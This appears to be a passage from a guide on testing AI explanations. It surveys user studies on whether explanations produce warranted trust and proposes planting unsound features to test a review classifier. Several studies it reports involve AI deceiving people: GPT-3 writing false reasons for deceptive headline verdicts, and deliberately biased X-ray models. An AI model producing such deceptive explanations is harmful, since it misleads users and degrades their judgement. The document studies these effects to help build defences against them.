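Unlike irrelevant detail, a false explanation misstates why a feature is predictive. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of false explanations in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI system's verdict on the headline and could revise their answer.

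Some verdicts were honest, while others deceptively called a true headline false or a false headline true. Half of the design used verdicts alone, and the other half added a reason. GPT-3, which newer language models have long since surpassed, wrote the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is false because".

The table shows how deceptive verdicts changed belief in the headlines, in points on the five-point scale.

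| Headline | Verdict alone | Further change with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

The false reasons made the deception significantly more effective for both kinds of headline. But the verdict alone had more than twice the effect that adding a reason did, so most of the deception would have occurred without any explanation.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did, which is the result the paper's title refers to. This may be partly because people rated headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. If people start out roughly right, honest explanations have less room to change their answers, however persuasive they are. Danry and colleagues suggest instead that the deceptive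 explanations may have been more novel or emotional. They had not planned the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations in advance.

The study also examined whether the reasons were logically valid, meaning that a reason's truth would guarantee that the verdict was right, even if the reason was in fact false. Among deceptive reasons for believing false headlines, invalid ones led to belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones, so poor logic offered some protection. The study did not find this protection for true headlines. Belief in them was 0.31 points lower with invalid reasons than with valid ones, which would mean that the invalid reasons deceived people more, but the difference was not significant.

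Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This would not help against the false story that angry customers write about "throwing a fit", because the story would be a good reason if customers did write that.

A designer cannot rely on careful or well-informed users to resist misleading explanations. People who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline believed false headlines slightly more when they saw deceptive reasons.

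### Reasons that people can check

An explanation is safer if it comes with evidence the reader can inspect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes fact-checking explanations that quoted passages from the evidence and related them to the AI system's verdict or its uncertainty. People who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. Earlier studies had found that summaries without quotations could persuade people of wrong conclusions. The paper acknowledges, however, that someone can choose quotations that support a false story. It also tested explanations from only one type of model, and later models may write more persuasive ones.

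The evidence for "fit" could be the numbers of positive and negative reviews that mention it, with a link to all of them. A reader could then see that almost nobody writes about throwing a fit. Five hand-picked reviews wouldn't be enough, because a determined designer could find five to support almost any explanation.

Another remedy is to give arguments against the model's answer as well as for it. Palod and colleagues tried this in their study of hard science and mathematics problems. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. No other type of explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers as much, but the groups were small, so the difference could be due to chance.

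The same study shows why users' opinions can't replace such tests. In 83.0% of cases, people said a one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, a higher rate than for any other explanation. But a different language model had written these arguments afterwards and had played no part in producing the answers. The text that the model that gave the answers had generated while working on the problem received the lowest rating, 56.5%.

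A two-sided explanation of a feature would include the best reason to doubt the feature. For the word "Chicago", that reason would be the instructions the writers of the fake reviews received.

### Bones on a chest X-ray

People can also miss a warning in an explanation that correctly shows what the model used. Regulators have hoped that doctors would catch faulty models by reviewing their explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 test of this by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. In the test, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used X-rays and other records to diagnose patients who had respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

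The clinicians then saw predictions from AI models. Half of them also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the prediction. Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
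|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Showing clinicians heatmaps clearly did not prevent all of the harm from biased models. The difference with heatmaps was about two points and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have prevented a good part of the harm or made things slightly worse.

This was a fairer test of an unintuitive feature than the bar exam study, because the screen did show what the biased model used. The clinicians knew that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, and the model was highlighting bones. But a patch of colour on a collarbone shows only where the model found something. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to realise that the colour meant bone density, that bone density indicated age, and that the model was treating age as if it were pneumonia. Jabbour similarly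 said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

A sentence such as "This score is high mainly because the patient's bones look old" would remove most of these steps. The trial did not test this kind of sentence, and it might be hard to generate automatically. Whoever maintains the model can find this kind of fault more easily than a doctor who sees one X-ray at a time, because they can compare its predictions for older and younger patients.

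### When nobody gives a reason

Showing only the prediction may not be safer, because predictions without explanations also misled people in the same experiments. Biased predictions shown without heatmaps reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Deceptive verdicts on headlines changed people's minds even without reasons. In the bar exam study, people with the least information still agreed about 69.5% of the time with a model that failed every Black man, and most of them did not mention race or gender as a problem.

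Palod and colleagues measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer, 43.9% among those who also saw an argument for it, and 40.9% among those who saw arguments on both sides. Half of all the answers were wrong, so people who saw only the answer did little better than the 50% expected from accepting answers at random.

Prior knowledge seemed to affect whether explanations helped. People who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 56.7% with arguments on both sides. Those who said they already knew the solution did best without an explanation, at 80.0%. These subgroups were small, but the pattern makes sense because people who can check an answer themselves don't need an argument for it. Users puzzled by a feature are usually more like the people who couldn't solve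 the problem. If they aren't given a reason, they may also invent one that nobody has checked.

Giving a doubtful reason is still no better than giving none. Adding false reasons to deceptive verdicts made people's beliefs worse, and adding explanations to Tom's salary prediction gave people new false beliefs about office plants. If the data support a reason, giving it is probably safer than leaving users to guess. Otherwise, the designer can tell users that the feature has predicted well and that nobody knows why, which is true and at least discourages them from treating their own guesses as facts.

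### Accident and intent

In the studies of headlines, routes and the bar exam, researchers set out to mislead people, but designers can produce similar effects by accident. In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) distinguish dark patterns, which are designs created to trick users, from explainability pitfalls, which are unintended harmful effects of explanations.

Their example comes from an earlier study in which people watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots took the same actions but explained them differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how useful each possible action would be. The researchers included these numbers as a baseline for the other two explanations and did not expect them to impress anyone.

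People trusted the numbers anyway. Those with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thinking, and one said it had an "aura of intelligence". They also thought the numbers might later help them diagnose the robot's behaviour, although the numbers contained no information about why one action was better than another. People without a background in AI couldn't understand the numbers, and took this as a sign that the robot must be clever.

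Showing a feature's weight could also mislead users. A designer might display "fit: −1.2" to be open about the model, but users might trust the prediction more because of a number they can't interpret.

Ehsan and Riedl say that pitfalls often become visible only after people start using an explanation, so designers need to study how different groups of users react to it. They also recommend training both designers and users, and using designs that make people stop and think, such as asking what would happen if an input were different. Such counterfactual questions need some care, because counterfactual explanations led people to recommend office plants.

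Testing with users won't stop someone who wants to deceive them, because the tests would only show that person whether the deception works. With routes like those in the study by Masters and colleagues, a shop owner might pay for the navigation system to send drivers past the shop. To protect users, someone who doesn't share the motive has to be able to examine the model and its data. An outside reviewer could have found the fault in the bar exam model by listing its inputs, without knowing why the designers had left them off the screen.

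An accidental pitfall can also become a deliberate dark pattern. Ehsan and Riedl note that anyone who knows about a pitfall can exploit it on purpose, and they list a company's pressure to win users by any means as one source of dark patterns. A team might add a chart of grades in good faith, then learn from a user study that it raises trust in good and bad models alike. If the team keeps the chart because customers like it, the effect on users is unchanged but no longer accidental.

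## Testing whether the explanation produced warranted trust

Warranted trust must fall when a feature doesn't deserve it, so a team can't judge an explanation only by whether more people accept the feature. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that feature-importance explanations have rarely led people to agree with a model when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. To find out whether giving people a reason for a feature does better, a team has to include features that people ought to reject, which Qu and colleagues did not do in their 300-person study.

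### Planting unsound features

Suppose a shop wants to test its explanations of a review classifier. It can create an unsound feature by copying the training data and deleting most of the positive reviews that contain "Tuesday" from the copy. A model trained on the copy will give "Tuesday" a negative weight. A screen that shows this weight describes the model correctly, but the shop knows that the deletions caused it. Users should therefore trust this model less than one trained on the original data.

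The team could plant 20 such words and mix them with 20 words that have passed the soundness checks. The planted words should look about as odd as the others, so that people can't do well just by rejecting whatever looks strangest.

The team then assigns people at random to four groups, which see the same reviews, predictions and highlighted words but different text.

| Group | Text beside "fit" |
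|---|---|
| No reason | (none) |
| Checked reason | Customers seldom mention fit when a part fits. In our data, 140 of the 200 reviews containing the word were negative. |
| Empty text | The model uses "fit" because the word affects its predictions. It learned from past reviews how much weight to give it. |
| Accuracy and confidence | The model is right about 90% of reviews. It is 77% sure that this one is negative. |

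The people who write the checked reasons shouldn't know which words are planted, so that the study tests the team's checking as well as the users' judgement. Given the planted word "Tuesday", a careful writer might look at another year's reviews, find no pattern and tell users so, while a careless one might make up a story about late deliveries.

Each group also needs to see wrong predictions, some with sound words and some with planted ones. If every wrong prediction came with a planted word, the team couldn't tell whether people had recognised a bad feature or just a wrong answer. Praise for "a perfect fit" is a sound feature, but it can still mislead the model. A review that mentions Tuesday can be negative for other reasons.

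Participants should earn a small bonus for each correct judgement, so that accepting everything costs them money. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents per judgement in their study of science and mathematics problems.

### Why acceptance is not enough

The table shows invented results for two possible reasons, one of which is persuasive and the other informative.

| Reason | Sound features accepted | Unsound features accepted | Difference |
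|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Persuasive | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Informative | 75% | 25% | 50 points |

People accept nearly twice as many sound features when given the persuasive reason, but their acceptance of unsound ones rises by the same number of percentage points. If half of the features are sound, people judge 55% of all features correctly with either the persuasive reason or no reason, and 75% with the informative reason.

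*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder case with real advice from an AI. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The paper warns against taking these results as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

The team should report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, along with the difference between them. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the text the model generated while working on the problem accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones. The difference was 21.0 points, compared with 20.8 points for people who saw arguments on both sides. By this measure, the model's own text helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones just as much as the two-sided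 arguments did, although according to the abstract only the two-sided arguments helped. The model's text also made people more willing to accept any answer, which is worse if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Small studies can't measure these differences well. With *n* judgements of each kind, the standard error of the difference between acceptance rates *p* and *q* is

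√[(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)) / *n*]

For rates of 75% and 65%, the standard error of the difference is 6.4 points if *n* is 100, as it was in each group of the study by Palod and colleagues. Two such groups could then have differences up to about 18 points apart by chance. If each group has 100 people who each judge six sound and six unsound words, *n* is 600 and the gap that chance could produce falls to about 7 points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because judgements by the same person or about the same word tend to be alike.

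### Text without content

The group with the empty text shows how much people respond to having any explanation at all. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this with a prototype app that recommended meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch.

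Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app used the mother's details, and the other ten saw empty ones, such as a request for details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four did in each of the other groups.

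These results are only suggestive because each group had ten people, all from an IT background. The empty explanations also had some content. One included the claim that the recommended meal would give "the best result", and the four people who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. A team should check its empty text for such claims. Eiband and colleagues advise comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise researchers can't attribute an effect to the content.

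Later work suggests that satisfaction ratings are especially bad at detecting empty explanations. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, but the useful ones led to significantly higher scores on a puzzle. People weren't significantly more satisfied with empty explanations than with none, so adding text doesn't always increase satisfaction. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared the same kinds of explanation in a task about when to claim a US Social Security pension. It argues that researchers rely too much on satisfaction and too little on what users do.

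### Switching and keeping

Judging features is only a means to an end, since the clerk's job is to judge reviews. Agreement with the model is a poor measure of how well the clerk uses it, because someone who agrees with a correct prediction may have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer alone, then show them the model's answer and let them change their own. They leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the model's, and calculate two rates from the rest:

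relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the model's right one / cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against the model's wrong one / cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong

The table gives invented results for two groups that each had 70 such cases.

| First answer | Model's answer | Cases per group | Switched, no reason | Switched, with reason |
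|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 40 | 16 | 26 |
| right | wrong | 30 | 9 | 18 |

Without a reason, relative AI reliance is 16/40, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is (30 − 9)/30, or 70%. With the reason, they are 26/40, or 65%, and (30 − 18)/30, or 40%. The reason led to ten more good switches and nine more bad ones, so the number of correct final answers rose only from 37 to 38. The reason would seem to have had almost no effect if we measured only accuracy, and to have worked well if we measured only agreement, because people took the model's answer 44 times instead of 25.

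Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in an experiment with 199 people, who each judged 16 hotel reviews from the collection by Ott and colleagues. The classifier was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its answers were wrong. Highlighting the important words raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

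Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people were not simply following the model more often, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. This conclusion is too strong, because their figures are compatible with a fall of up to about ten points, as large as the rise in AI reliance. They also define reliance as appropriate only if people with the model do better than either would alone. The participants did not meet this standard, because with highlighted words they got 56.3% of the reviews right, not significantly more than the 53.9% they had got right on their own.

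The two rates can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-importance explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Reporting only one rate could make the examples look clearly good or clearly bad.

Asking participants for a first answer makes them think about the case before they see the prediction. If the real product shows the prediction immediately, its users may be less careful than the participants were. The team can check this by adding a group that sees everything at once and comparing its accuracy with the other participants' accuracy.

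### Stating only accuracy and confidence

A checked reason takes work to produce, so it should do better than a plain statement of the model's reliability. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) studied such statements without reasons in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Their 373 participants each judged ten short accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident, half of which contained lies. A fictitious AI lie detector scored each account from −50 (confident that it was a lie) to 50 (confident that it was true), and participants then gave their own score on the same scale. One group knew that the detector was 54% accurate, and the other knew that it was 89% accurate.

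Participants relied only slightly more on a detector that was 89% accurate than on one that was 54% accurate, which is barely better than chance. When the detector called an account a lie, they moved the score towards "true" by an average of 17.0 points on a 100-point scale with the more accurate detector and 21.8 points with the less accurate one.

People also lost much of the benefit of the good detector. Its scores had an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a random true account had a 90% chance of scoring higher than a random lie. The scores of the people who used it had an AUC of 0.76. With the poor detector, the AUC was 0.57 for people and 0.54 for the detector, and the difference was not significant.

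The title refers to another result, that people moved further from "lie" verdicts when the detector was more confident. The scale itself could produce much of this effect. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered 20 would be 25 points away from a verdict of −5 and 65 points away from one of −45, but only 15 and 25 points away from verdicts of 5 and 45. A mild tendency to believe people could therefore look like a rejection of confident accusations. Participants didn't first answer without seeing the detector's verdict, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

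In the shop's study, this group would learn nothing about individual words, because the same accuracy figure would appear beside "fit" and "Tuesday". It would probably be no better than the group with no text at telling sound features from planted ones. But it might use the predictions as well as the group with checked reasons does. If so, the shop could state only the model's accuracy and confidence, unless its users also need to spot bad features.

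### Other measures

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that a team can easily choose the wrong explanation if it asks the wrong question. The study used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. The AI misjudged a quarter of the meals. One explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

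In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. This is a proxy task, a stand-in for the work people would really do with the system. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with help from the AI's answers and explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5), predicting the AI | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust (1 to 5), judging the meals | 3.44 | 3.68 |
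| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the explanation that showed similar meals more in the proxy task and the one that showed ingredients more in the real task, and both differences were significant. The proxy task therefore failed to predict which explanation real users would trust. In the real task, people put more trust in the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors, so a team that relied on those trust ratings would have chosen it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

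Asking whether the model should use "fit" is also somewhat like a proxy task, because it makes people study an explanation they might otherwise skip. The shop should therefore ask only after participants have judged all the reviews. Thinking aloud may have a similar effect. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud while judging the meals, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task.

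Trust ratings can show whether people are willing to use a system, but they predict behaviour only roughly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trust ratings explained about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI's advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, average trust was almost the same with and without highlighted words (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), although relative AI reliance differed by nine points. Ratings are more useful if one group uses the damaged model and another uses the sound one. If both groups report the same trust, at least some of it is unwarranted. Ratings also need to be compared with those of people shown the empty text, because irrelevant detail alone raised trust in the bar exam study.

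Confidence is informative only when compared with correctness. People should be more confident in their right answers than their wrong ones, and a good explanation should increase that difference. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Without Usefulness* that well-written explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy on any of five tasks. They attribute the extra confidence to the presence of text, not its content. But they used two language models as judges in place of human readers, so a team would still have to test its explanations on people.

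The time people spend on a reason can show that they didn't read it, since nobody can read the 21 words about "fit" and think about them in two seconds. A longer time is harder to interpret because it may reflect either careful thought or confusion.

People's reasons, written in their own words, can show what they think the feature means. A good answer for "fit" would give the reason and not just an example of the word in use. A good answer for "Tuesday" would express doubt. The person scoring the answers shouldn't know which group wrote them. Written comments can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in ratings. In the bar exam study, Correll and colleagues counted 19 comments that described their discriminatory model as fair.

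How well people perform without the model shows whether they learned something they can use on their own. The shop could end the session with a few new reviews from a different shop, shown without predictions or highlighted words.

### Before release

Published results are a poor substitute for testing the actual users. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and many of the tasks had little to do with what the participants knew. Before showing an explanation to users, a team should be able to confirm the following:

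- The participants included people who will use the explanation at work, such as returns clerks, and there were enough of them to detect a difference that matters.
- The study included planted features that looked as odd as the sound ones, and wrong predictions with both. The people who wrote the reasons didn't know which features were planted.
- The team decided before the study which results would stop it from showing a feature with its reason. The shop might stop if people with checked reasons accept more unsound features than people with no reason, or if they distinguish sound from unsound features no better than people with the empty text. It might also stop if bad switches increase more than good ones. A hospital should set stricter limits.
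- The team has a plan for features that fail. If the feature is sound but the reason misleads people, the team rewrites the reason and tests it again. If the feature is unsound, the team corrects the model and not just the screen.
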